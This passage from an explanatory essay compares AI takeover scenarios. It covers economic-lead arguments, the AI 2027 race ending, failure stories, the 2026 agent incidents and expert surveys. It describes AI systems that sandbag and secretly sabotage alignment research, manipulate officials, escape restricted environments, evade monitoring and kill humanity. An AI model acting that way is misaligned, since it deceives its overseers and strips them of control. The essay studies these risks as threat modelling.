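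Davidson thinks copying is a more serious problem for the argument. American companies would want to sell their new products everywhere, and foreign engineers would take them apart. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model trained to reason at length, made such systems easier for others to reproduce. To prevent copying, the government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

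Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that if a country with superintelligent AI advances at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers will still need months to understand one of its products, which will be obsolete by the time they can copy it. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should also speed up copying, since people copying a product start with useful clues.

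Kokotajlo assumed that one country would be far ahead of everyone else in AI for months, while Davidson assumed that other countries would own or rent something nearly as good. Davidson then accepted that a six-month gap could make copying too slow during a rapid intelligence explosion. But he expected the others to get equally good AI once the explosion ended, and they might still catch up industrially if the new factories took years to build. Kokotajlo thinks the leader's industrial lead would be too large by then.

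A company would have an even harder job. Davidson supposes that it has the only frontier AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If it has nine months before somebody else catches up in AI, doubling its capital every month would give it $512 trillion, enough to overtake the rest of the world. But Davidson estimated that capital would double only once a year just after AI reaches human level, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should start when the AI was more advanced. This made the company's success more plausible to him, but he would still bet against it.

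The company would also need suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks it could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a competitor. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hire away its employees or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson expects that going around ASML would still take many months, which a company with a short lead can't spare.

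Even total economic dominance might not give a country control over others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet America can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but he thinks a country with such a large economic lead would eventually have the technology to stop its enemies from retaliating.

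The same objection weakens Kokotajlo's historical argument. The world of 1910 could not have destroyed Germany's cities within hours. The United States of 1990 had far better weapons than anyone had in 1960, but the world of 1960 could still have made a war of conquest disastrous for it.

### The race ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The scenario follows a leading project month by month and has a hopeful ending and a "race" ending, in which AI takes over.

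The fictional company OpenBrain starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. In January 2027 it decides not to release its newest model, Agent-2. China steals Agent-2 the next month, and the Chinese company DeepCent remains only about two months behind. By September, 300,000 copies of a newer model, Agent-4, are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

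Agent-4 has learned to succeed at its tasks and to seem honest. It secretly sabotages research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to the model improves its work on some alignment tasks, which suggests that it had been doing badly on purpose and the noise interfered. Somebody leaks a memo they wrote to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because a pause might let China take the lead.

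The successor, Agent-5, gives such good advice that officials come to depend on it. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last plausible chance to stay in control, though hardly anyone realises it. During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American armed forces that they need its weapons to match China's, and DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Robots fill special economic zones in both countries.

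In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. It serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though people believe it will serve everyone. People live in luxury until mid-2030, when they get in the way of its expanding factories and it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

Much of this matches Kokotajlo's revised version of the soft-takeoff scenario. A company with a lead of a few months keeps its best systems to itself. Its AI takes control of the company, then uses the company's influence to gain control of a government. The AI has already transformed the economy by the time it kills anyone.

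The takeoff itself isn't soft, though, because only nine months pass between the first AI that outperforms the best human programmers and one that outperforms people at every kind of thinking. The rapid self-improvement inside one company and the hidden plot are closer to brain-in-a-box, while the arms race and the robot economy that needs people's land are closer to the Production Web. Officials who depend on a system they can't check could come from either part of *What failure looks like*.

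OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027* also isn't decisive, so the scenario isn't an example of one project beating everybody else. Agent-5 would rather bargain with its Chinese rival than fight it, and the outcome becomes unipolar only when one system replaces them both.

The authors have since revised two of their assumptions. In July 2025, they moved their median forecast for the superhuman programmer back by a year and a half. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

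The other change is a smaller lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026. Its scenario therefore gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind.

### How long leads last now

People now assume that the gaps between the leading AI companies are shorter than the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought a project would need. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* suggested that, on recent trends, an American company might lead by three months, or 0.25 years. Progress would have to be 120 times faster than in the industrial era for that lead to be worth thirty years of industrial-era progress, and 360 times faster for the one-month lead in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Both leads are rough guesses.

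Open models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind the best models, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A project with Kokotajlo's minimum lead would therefore be about as far ahead of its nearest competitor as the best companies now are ahead of open models. The small gap also supports Davidson's assumption that other countries would have fairly good AI of their own, at least if companies keep releasing open models and the gap stays about the same.

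But comparisons of released models may understate companies' private leads. In *AI 2027*, competitors release models in July 2027 that are nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain, which is about six months ahead, releases a stronger model only in response. Until then, the competitors' models are probably better than anything OpenBrain sells, so a public ranking would put a competitor first.

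Real companies also use models that they haven't released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. This doesn't show how far ahead OpenAI was, because its competitors may have had equally good unreleased models. A company that releases its models early can look further ahead than it is.

A ranking also can't show how much of a company's progress comes from its own secrets, which is what matters most after Kokotajlo's correction. If leads really are short, it is probably because companies learn from one another quickly or make similar discoveries independently. This could change if AI systems did most of the research and companies stopped releasing their best models. Outsiders would then have trouble telling whether a company was pulling ahead or just had no new product to release.

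## What each scenario assumes about society, and how likely experts judged it

For AI systems to take control of the future, they have to be capable enough, and people have to let it happen or fail to stop it. In their first post, Clarke and Martin sort the stories by speed, the number of winners and what is wrong with the systems' goals. In the second post, written with Clarke's help, Martin asks what the AI and society would each have to be like for each story to happen.

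### Martin's four assumptions

Martin compares the stories on four points. *Crucial decisions* are mistakes that companies or governments must make for the scenario to happen, such as releasing a dangerous system or ignoring an accident. *Competitive pressure* is the incentive to keep deploying AI despite known danger, and it often explains why people make those mistakes. *Takeover capability* is how capable the AI must be to seize control from its starting position. *Hackability* is how far case-by-case fixes can correct the AI's behavior.

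The table condenses his judgements, which he calls best guesses.

| Story | Decisions that go wrong | Competitive pressure | Takeover capability needed | Hackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | Building the system, perhaps releasing it | Matters little once the system is out | Enough to win from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time for fixes |
| Flash economy | Building the systems and sharing the breakthrough | Strong, because the benefits come early | High, but the systems first build their own infrastructure | Perhaps high, but there is no time |
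| *What failure looks like*, part one | Automating widely, responding poorly to warning signs | Quite strong | Almost none, because people hand over power | Intermediate |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | The same, plus a poor response to small disasters | Somewhat strong, with much effort spent on repairs | Enough to seize the sensors from inside the economy | Lower than in part one |
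| Production Web | The same as in the row above | Very strong, with little effort spent on repairs | Somewhat lower than in the row above | Similar to the row above |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | Carrying on through an escalating series of disasters | Strong | Lower still, because the systems strike when society is vulnerable | Low |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | One group centralises research and gains a strong lead | Probably a race for military or economic dominance | Very high, because the rivals also have advanced AI | Too low to align the leading system in time |

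Martin argues that a story becomes less plausible the more separate decisions have to go wrong. If five independent decisions each have a 50% chance of going wrong, all five will go wrong about 3% of the time.

It also matters how many companies have to make the same mistake. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, one is enough. If 200 companies could build the system and each had an independent 1% chance of releasing it carelessly, the chance that at least one did so would be about 87%. In the Production Web, a single careless company would change little, because the scenario requires a large part of the economy to take part. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, argues more generally that danger grows with the number of organisations able to build such systems, since some will be less cautious than others.

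### Extraordinary machines or years of mistakes

The brain-in-a-box story requires a supremely capable system but only one or two mistakes by society. In the slow stories, society gives AI systems power, so they don't have to seize it and can be much less capable. But those stories then need a reason why so many organisations keep deploying the systems for years while things visibly go wrong. Martin treats these assumptions as substitutes, so a story without very fast progress has to assume an ineffective human response instead.

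The abilities an AI needs to take over depend largely on where it starts. A system in a laboratory has to hack, persuade or buy its way to power. Systems that already run factories and drones only have to defeat the people who try to regain control of them, and skill at robotics may help more with that than skill at persuasion.

Nobody knows how large an advantage an AI system would need to take over. Martin mentions an economic comparison, which suggests it would need a substantial share of the world's resources before trying, and a historical one, which suggests it might not need to be much more intelligent than a smart human. People may also make takeover easier by forgetting how to do the work they have handed to AI.

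Martin also varies the assumptions to create new scenarios. In one, the winning system is barely ahead of its rivals but has "a single good trick", such as an exceptional talent for manipulation or a particular deadly technology. This scenario doesn't require a huge research lead, but it assumes that human society has a weakness that one trick can exploit.

In another, which he calls "compounding disasters", competition is fierce, people make terrible decisions and the early systems do a lot of direct damage. An AI adviser misleads a government into ruinous policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Each disaster leaves society less able to prevent the next, so the systems that finally take over needn't be especially capable.

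### Fixable until it isn't

Martin thinks people's safety has a U-shaped relationship with how easy AI is to correct. If fixes always work, people can keep correcting systems until they are safe. If fixes never work, people see early accidents they can't repair, and they may slow down until they have a real solution. The worst case is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones. By the time they fail, people have handed a great deal over to AI because fixes had worked for years.

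As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose each generation of AI takes over another tenth of the economy and causes one accident. People stop building AI after three accidents in a row that they can't fix, but they can no longer back out once AI runs 60% of the economy.

| How long fixes work | When people stop | Share of the economy AI runs by then |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Generation 3 | 30%, so people can still back out |
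| Through generation 2 | Generation 5 | 50%, so people can still back out |
| Through generation 3 | Generation 6 | 60%, which is too late |
| Through generation 7 | Generation 10 | 100%, which is far too late |
| Always | They don't need to | 100%, with systems that do what people want |

If fixes work through generation 7, people pass the point of no return in generation 6, before any repair has failed, so stopping at the first failed repair would be too late. A society that is good at patching its machines could therefore end up worse off than one that is very bad at it.

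The scenarios at the safe end of the table assume that people will see the accidents and stop. One of the two authors noted in a comment on the first post that the accidents might never appear. If AI systems learn to plan for the very long term before they learn to share human goals, each one may work out soon after it starts running that it should behave well and wait. People could not then fix alignment case by case, and they would still get no warning. Carlsmith adds that the ability to see the benefits of power may be much the same as the ability to see the consequences of getting caught. If so, the period in which clumsy systems give themselves away could be very short.

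Martin thinks current methods lead to the dangerous middle, at least for outer misalignment. The most workable approach he knows of is to train systems to make the world look good to human judges, and he expects this to succeed until the systems can fool the judges. He accepts that we might get lucky, since the methods that produce the most useful systems might also produce the most correctable ones.

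### Two answers about one story

The two posts disagree about how much competitive pressure *Another (outer) alignment failure story* needs. In the first, Clarke and Martin infer from the story's additional warning shots that it needs either more pressure than part one of *What failure looks like* does, or faster progress. In the second, Martin says it needs less pressure. People in the story work together on repair after repair, which companies in a desperate race wouldn't do.

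Each inference makes sense because the first post is about whether to stop using AI, and the second is about whether to spend money and time repairing it. An airline can have overwhelming reasons not to ground its fleet and still readily pay for a better warning light. Martin's summary lists incentives to keep deploying AI separately from pressure to fix small errors. In the later story, people could easily be under more pressure to keep using AI than in part one, but less pressure to skimp on repairs.

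A company that fixes every fault its engineers find has shown that it can afford repairs, but this isn't evidence that it could afford to stop.

### Nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases

Martin uses two imaginary histories to consider how strong the pressure to deploy dangerous AI could be. In one, the United States and the Soviet Union use nuclear weapons in every war where they would bring a temporary advantage, and destroy the world in the 1950s. In the other, the whole world stops expanding its use of fossil fuels in the 1960s, as soon as there is plausible evidence of climate change. Both seem unrealistic. People actually showed restraint with nuclear weapons and delayed acting on climate change, and either response could be a guide to what they will do about AI.

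Carlsmith gives further examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, quite possibly too much. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People also don't clone humans, which he attributes mainly to ethics rather than technical difficulty. Companies have selfish reasons for caution too. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

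Martin also finds the Cold War's many near misses encouraging, following an argument by the researcher Anders Sandberg. If there had been ten, each with an even chance of ending in war, the odds of escaping them all would have been about 1 in 1,000, so something was probably restraining both sides. One objection is that nobody would be here to count the near misses if one had killed everybody. Sandberg answers that near misses should then look rarest when the arsenals were largest, but the record shows roughly the opposite. He expects this pattern because few histories with many near misses in those years would have left survivors.

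On the other side, Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments discussed it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. Those who cause emissions bear only a small part of the harm, and something similar could apply to AI. Suppose a company gains $1 billion by deploying a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but nearly all of it would fall on other people. If companies did this a thousand times, the chance of at least one such disaster would be almost 10%.

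Carlsmith also explains why people might use AI that they don't trust. He imagines chimpanzees, genetically engineered to be smarter than humans, that can design vaccines and help candidates win elections but would seize power if they got the chance. People would find it very hard not to ask them for a vaccine during a pandemic, and candidates who refused their help would lose to candidates who accepted it.

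He is cautious about the comparison with climate change, since AI might do harm sooner, more directly and in ways that are easier to trace to someone. Martin similarly argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons would hold only if a small version of the disaster had already happened, the harm followed quickly from the decision, and people knew beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic.

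These conditions suggest that the two comparisons suit different scenarios. An agent that breaks into another company does sudden, traceable harm, so nuclear restraint is a reasonable guide to how people would respond to early signs of part two. In part one and the Production Web, the losses build up over years while most people get richer, and no single company causes them. Climate change, where the response has been weaker, is a better guide to those scenarios.

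### What companies and governments did in 2026

The accidents of 2026 were a partial test, because people had to decide how to respond to them. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. It barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

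These decisions count against the Production Web and part two, which depend on companies carrying on despite obvious trouble. They fit *Another (outer) alignment failure story* much better, because people in that story also notice a fault, repair it and continue. Later in October, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. We would see the same sequence if such repairs were going to work forever, so we can't use it to tell which part of the U we are in.

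Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving model capabilities to safety, monitoring and similar work, and that the company had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if progress on security was unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continued, making up for a little of the lost time.

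The six-week delay is some evidence against the strongest versions of competitive pressure, because recent guesses put the leading companies only one to three months apart. Still, six weeks is short for a company that had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, and that company was an AI developer. In the Production Web, the pressure falls on all the companies that use AI, and they can keep automating with the models they already have.

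Other events of the year support the slow scenarios. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Company boards face the same dilemma in the Production Web. Anthropic's later delay shows that such a rule doesn't determine what a company will do, but the company was still unwilling to promise a pause without that lead.

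*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The employees write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which supports the assumption that the slow stories most need. But they fear something closer to a fast story, in which AI research speeds up until nobody can understand or control the results. A race between companies could lead to the self-improvement in the brain-in-a-box story, so supporters of either kind of story can cite the letter.

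The companies' leaders then said much the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they like, but that competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump are obstacles to doing it together.

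On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. At the end of November, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. By then, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first appeal without new laws or real enforcement.

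Governments have not yet made a binding agreement that would resolve the boards' dilemma, which makes the Production Web scenario more plausible, but eleven weeks is too little time to conclude that they never will. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. He may be right about the costs even if the danger is real, and his objection gives a government that wants faster progress a respectable reason to wait.

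Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's proposals, argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can set an example of responsible practice, and that this encourages its competitors to race as well. He thinks a company could set the same example from second place.

The clearest support for the fast scenarios is that companies that paused releases still have the models. Ya Libnan also reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If companies keep such models but don't release them, people will learn less about them from ordinary use, and the most advanced systems will work mainly inside a few laboratories, perhaps on building their successors. That is closer to brain-in-a-box, or to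 a soft takeoff in which the leading companies keep their progress private. Unlike a ban on releases, Amodei's proposed pause before each new model helps develop the next would address this danger directly.

### The survey of safety researchers

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 75 (56%) responded, and the three published a summary in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible. Clarke and Martin give these averages.

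| Scenario | Mean share |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence", in which a single system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part one | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The figures in the table assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe. Somebody who accepts them and puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% would give the superintelligence scenario a 1.6% chance, or 0.08% if they put the overall risk at 0.5%. Carlsmith instead estimated the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he put at about 5% in April 2021 and over 10% by May 2022. He calls the estimate highly unstable. It covers fast and slow takeovers by one system or many, so it doesn't favour any one scenario.

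The survey results are not entirely consistent. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett report an average of between 15% and 18% for each of the five named scenarios. War and misuse were separate scenarios, so their total should be at least 30%, not 26%. The 26% may be what is left of 100% after subtracting the other categories, because Clarke and Martin calculate the total for the three takeover scenarios as 49%.

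The averages also obscure how much the researchers disagreed. A few people gave very high numbers, which pulled the averages for the five named scenarios above the medians of 10% to 12.5%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a chance of 10% or less. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

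Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett point out that these respondents may have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first, so their lower estimates are not necessarily evidence against brain-in-a-box.

The results provide almost no evidence about the Production Web, which Critch published seven months after the survey. The survey also had no separate category for soft takeoff with a single winner, although Kokotajlo had described it a year before the survey. Some respondents may have counted such scenarios under "other", which had the highest median at 20%. At least a few of the scenarios respondents described under "other" were variations on the three takeover scenarios, and most of the rest had no public write-up. The survey also predates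 today's AI agents and the accidents of 2026.

Newer surveys have asked different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that five had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes even if people take practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. These categories don't correspond to individual takeover scenarios. Dangerous capabilities could lead to brain-in-a-box or to part two of *What failure looks like*, and power might become concentrated without any misaligned AI.

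*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a survey about why estimates of the overall danger range from practically zero to 99%. It found that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, even if they are skilled in machine learning. The researchers who answered in 2020 knew those ideas well, but many of them had chosen their jobs because they already found the danger convincing. Carlsmith admits that he and the colleagues he talks to most have the same bias.

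## How to tell which scenario a text describes

The sentence "AI systems gradually take control of the economy" could summarise at least five of these stories: both parts of *What failure looks like*, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the slower Production Web, and soft takeoff with a single winner. Their causes and remedies differ, so it's hard to judge whether the sentence is plausible without knowing which story it describes.

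### Three variables

Clarke and Martin tell the scenarios apart by speed, the number of systems that take over, and what is wrong with the systems' goals. They use "speed" to mean whether AI abilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest. If each of these three variables has two values, there are eight combinations.

| | One winner, outer misalignment | One winner, inner misalignment | Many systems, outer misalignment | Many systems, inner misalignment |
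|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Brain-in-a-box | Brain-in-a-box | Flash economy | No story |
| Slow | Soft takeoff | Soft takeoff | *What failure looks like*, part one; *Another (outer) alignment failure story*; Production Web | *What failure looks like*, part two |

Three of the stories have the same values on all these variables, though Clarke and Martin write that the variables are enough to distinguish the scenarios. To separate the three, they also ask how far the training objective is from what people want. They think it is closest in part one of *What failure looks like*, further away in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, and furthest in the Production Web, where the machines maximise production and don't try to win human approval at all.

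They expect the point of no return to come earlier when the objective is worse. Of these three stories, the Production Web should therefore reach it first, because its companies can start using up farmland and water without first controlling any sensors. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because Critch's companies also keep people content with cheap goods until they no longer have to.

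In a scenario that fit the empty cell, several systems would become superintelligent within months, each with a goal that nobody chose. It would be much like part two of *What failure looks like*, but at the speed of the flash economy. Nothing obvious rules it out, so the cell may be empty only by chance.

Martin later invented two stories that can't be distinguished from similar scenarios using the three variables. In "Automated War", AI systems run armies of drones and serve their own countries well, but they misjudge one another and their chances of winning, and end up fighting destructive wars they had committed to in advance. In "Failed Production Web", automated companies keep trying to defraud each other until their machines start fighting, and people die as a side effect. The distinguishing feature of both stories is how the machines treat each other, which Clarke and Martin list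 as a further variable but don't explore.

Clarke and Martin also list how well the systems can plan and how broad their abilities are, but these factors don't help to tell the scenarios apart, because every scenario involves capable systems that pursue long-term goals. They say explicitly that the systems in part one of *What failure looks like* are not narrow tools, though readers sometimes assume they are, perhaps because each system has a job such as policing.

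### The stories side by side

In this table, "open" means that the story's author doesn't settle the point.

| Story | Who has control at the end | Cause of the failure | Time span | Point of no return | Fate of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | One AI system | A wrong goal, either the one in training or an accidental one | Days to months | When the system is too capable to stop, perhaps while it is still in the laboratory | Usually extinction |
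| *What failure looks like*, part one | Many systems, none dominant | Measurable proxies drift away from what people value | Years, exact length open | No single moment | Loss of influence, survival open |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Many systems | The machines come to pursue good reports | Years, exact length open | When the machines can seize the sensors | Death or complete powerlessness |
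| *What failure looks like*, part two | Many influence-seeking systems | Training produces goals that nobody chose | A slow build-up and usually a sudden breakdown, exact length open | When society couldn't recover from a joint failure | Loss of control, survival open |
| Production Web | A network of automated companies | Competition to produce more | Years, date of extinction open | Before people agree that the companies are dangerous, exact moment open | Extinction |
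| Flash economy | Three software organisations | Competition to produce more | Little more than a year to dominance, date of extinction open | Probably within the first year, exact moment open | Extinction |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | One project or its AI | Open | Several years | When the lead becomes decisive, or earlier | Open |

The soft takeoff row has the most gaps because Kokotajlo argued only that one project could gain the ability to dominate the world. He worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might use that ability, but he didn't explain how it would become misaligned or what it would do to people. A text in which the leading project's AI hides its goals for years and then kills everyone may well be a soft takeoff story, but those details don't come from Kokotajlo.

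### Six questions for a reader

A reader can identify most takeover stories by asking six questions:

1. Who holds control at the end?
2. Did they seize it, did people hand it over, or did people lose it to competition?
3. Why do the systems' aims differ from ours?
4. How long does it take?
5. Would aligning each system with its owner have prevented it?
6. Would stopping one project have prevented it?

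The table above covers who, why and how long. The stories imply these answers to the other questions:

| Story | How control passes to the machines | Would aligning each system prevent it? | Would stopping one project prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | They seize it | Yes | Yes, until another project builds a similar system |
| *What failure looks like*, part one | People hand it over | Yes | No |
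| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | People hand over most of it, and the machines seize the rest | Yes | No |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | People hand over much of it, and the machines seize the rest | Yes | No |
| Production Web | People lose it to competition | Not by itself, according to Critch; yes, according to Christiano | No |
| Flash economy | People lose it to competition, with some threats at the end | Unclear, since the organisations may have no owners | Only before the software is public, and perhaps not for long |
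| Soft takeoff with one winner | The winner seizes it, perhaps through a government | It would prevent an AI takeover, but people could still use the AI to take over | Perhaps, though the runner-up might then pull ahead |

It can be hard to tell whether machines seized power or people handed it over, because the two scenarios look alike later on. They differ in how the machines first got their power. Christiano told Filan to imagine that people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, people have no other way to get the work done. AI systems do almost everything, and they would oppose any attempt to undo the change and could stop it. A society that handed over its power willingly may then be no freer than one that machines conquered.

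The systems' aims can also differ from ours for more than one reason. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes an AI Impacts example in which Bob uses a misaligned AI because it benefits him, and the rest of the world loses: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". This outcome requires both a misaligned AI and a person willing to use it at other people's expense, so blaming only one of them would be misleading. Similarly, in the Production Web, companies adopt the software to avoid falling behind, and the software's objectives turn out to conflict with human survival.

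The question about aligning each system is probably the most useful of the six, because the answer shows where an author would look for a remedy. But it assumes that every system has an owner whose wishes are worth following. The flash economy's organisations run on public software and hold their own money, so it isn't clear whose wishes they should follow. In "Automated War", the systems represent their countries' aims well and still fight a catastrophic war. An author who answers "no" may have a scenario like that in mind, or may worry about owners who want to take over the world.

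A text that describes how to stop one project but doesn't mention its rivals probably assumes that the leader is far ahead. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, a government that shut down the right laboratory might prevent the takeover that year, but if the important discovery were easy to repeat, it would have to shut down the next laboratory too.

### The pairs that people confuse most often

*What failure looks like*, part one, and the Production Web both begin with useful machines in a growing economy, and in both, people notice that something is wrong but can't fix it. They differ in how much the failure depends on competition, so one way to tell them apart is to imagine that the organisation has no rivals. The only police force in a city can still learn to hide crime, as in part one, because it is scored on reported crime. A company with no competitors could let its board check every important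 decision, which would remove the pressure behind the Production Web. The test is imperfect, because Clarke and Martin think part one probably also needs competition to explain why people adopt the machines so widely. But part one's proxies, such as reported crime, would fail even if competition stopped once the machines were in place.

The Production Web and the flash economy are easy to confuse because Critch calls the flash economy "The Production Web, v.1d", so a text that cites "the Production Web" could mean either one. People have years to respond in the Production Web but only months in the flash economy. A text that describes a long series of failed reforms therefore isn't about the flash economy, even if it includes many automated companies.

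Brain-in-a-box and the flash economy are both fast, and both may involve AI systems that improve themselves, but they differ in the number of winners. The flash economy ends with three organisations that divide the planet because none of them wants a war with the others, while brain-in-a-box ends with one system that has nobody to bargain with. Copies of a superintelligence count as a single winner if they all share a goal and a plan. One superintelligence might run millions of copies, so the number of AI programs isn't a good guide to the scenario.

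A soft takeoff can end the same way as brain-in-a-box. Clarke and Martin say that a single winner's victory would look a lot like the classic superintelligence scenario, except that it would happen in a world already very different from today's. The difference between the two scenarios is that in brain-in-a-box, hardly anyone else has advanced AI when the winner pulls ahead, whereas in a soft takeoff the winner has to get past rivals whose AI is nearly as good.

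Those rivals could also join forces. Kokotajlo thought they would find this harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on unusually talented people who talk to each other face to face. In brain-in-a-box, there may be no time to form an alliance, because the people who would need to join may not know that the system exists.

People may confuse takeoff speed with whether there is a single winner, because a single winner is easiest to imagine in a fast takeoff. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, explains that a hard takeoff, an older name for a fast one, would let an AI gain a decisive strategic advantage very quickly, making it much more important to get the AI's values right on the first try. As the title suggests, an AI might gain the same advantage without a fast takeoff. Evidence that AI is improving steadily therefore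 counts against brain-in-a-box, but it doesn't rule out a single winner.

The two parts of *What failure looks like* are the hardest pair to tell apart, because Christiano sets them in the same world and expects the problems to interact. They differ in what an AI would do once nobody could ever switch it off or retrain it. If an AI running a police force gained that kind of permanent control over its city, a part-one AI would keep reported crime low because that is its goal, while a part-two AI would stop trying because low figures were only a way to gain influence.

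Violence is a less reliable test. Clarke and Martin expect more of it in part two of *What failure looks like*, but the machines in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* also fight people to control the sensors, so the two might look the same to an observer. Christiano also describes a bloodless version of part two.

### Words that mislead

"Slow" usually describes how AI improves before a takeover, not how long the takeover lasts. In part two of *What failure looks like*, AI may improve over many years and people may then lose control within days. The word "slow" therefore doesn't imply that people would have plenty of time to react.

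"Gradual" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the progress of AI or the decline of human influence. In part one of *What failure looks like*, both are gradual. In a soft takeoff with one winner, AI improves gradually but people may lose their influence all at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the word mainly for the decline of human influence, which could be gradual even if some technical advances were sudden.

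"Loss of control" is vague unless the author specifies who has lost control of what. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of several hundred agents for a few days before people stopped them. That was an important loss of control in the ordinary sense, but humanity didn't lose control of its future. A report that counts "loss of control incidents" may therefore be about events far less severe than the one meant by a forecast of "loss of control".

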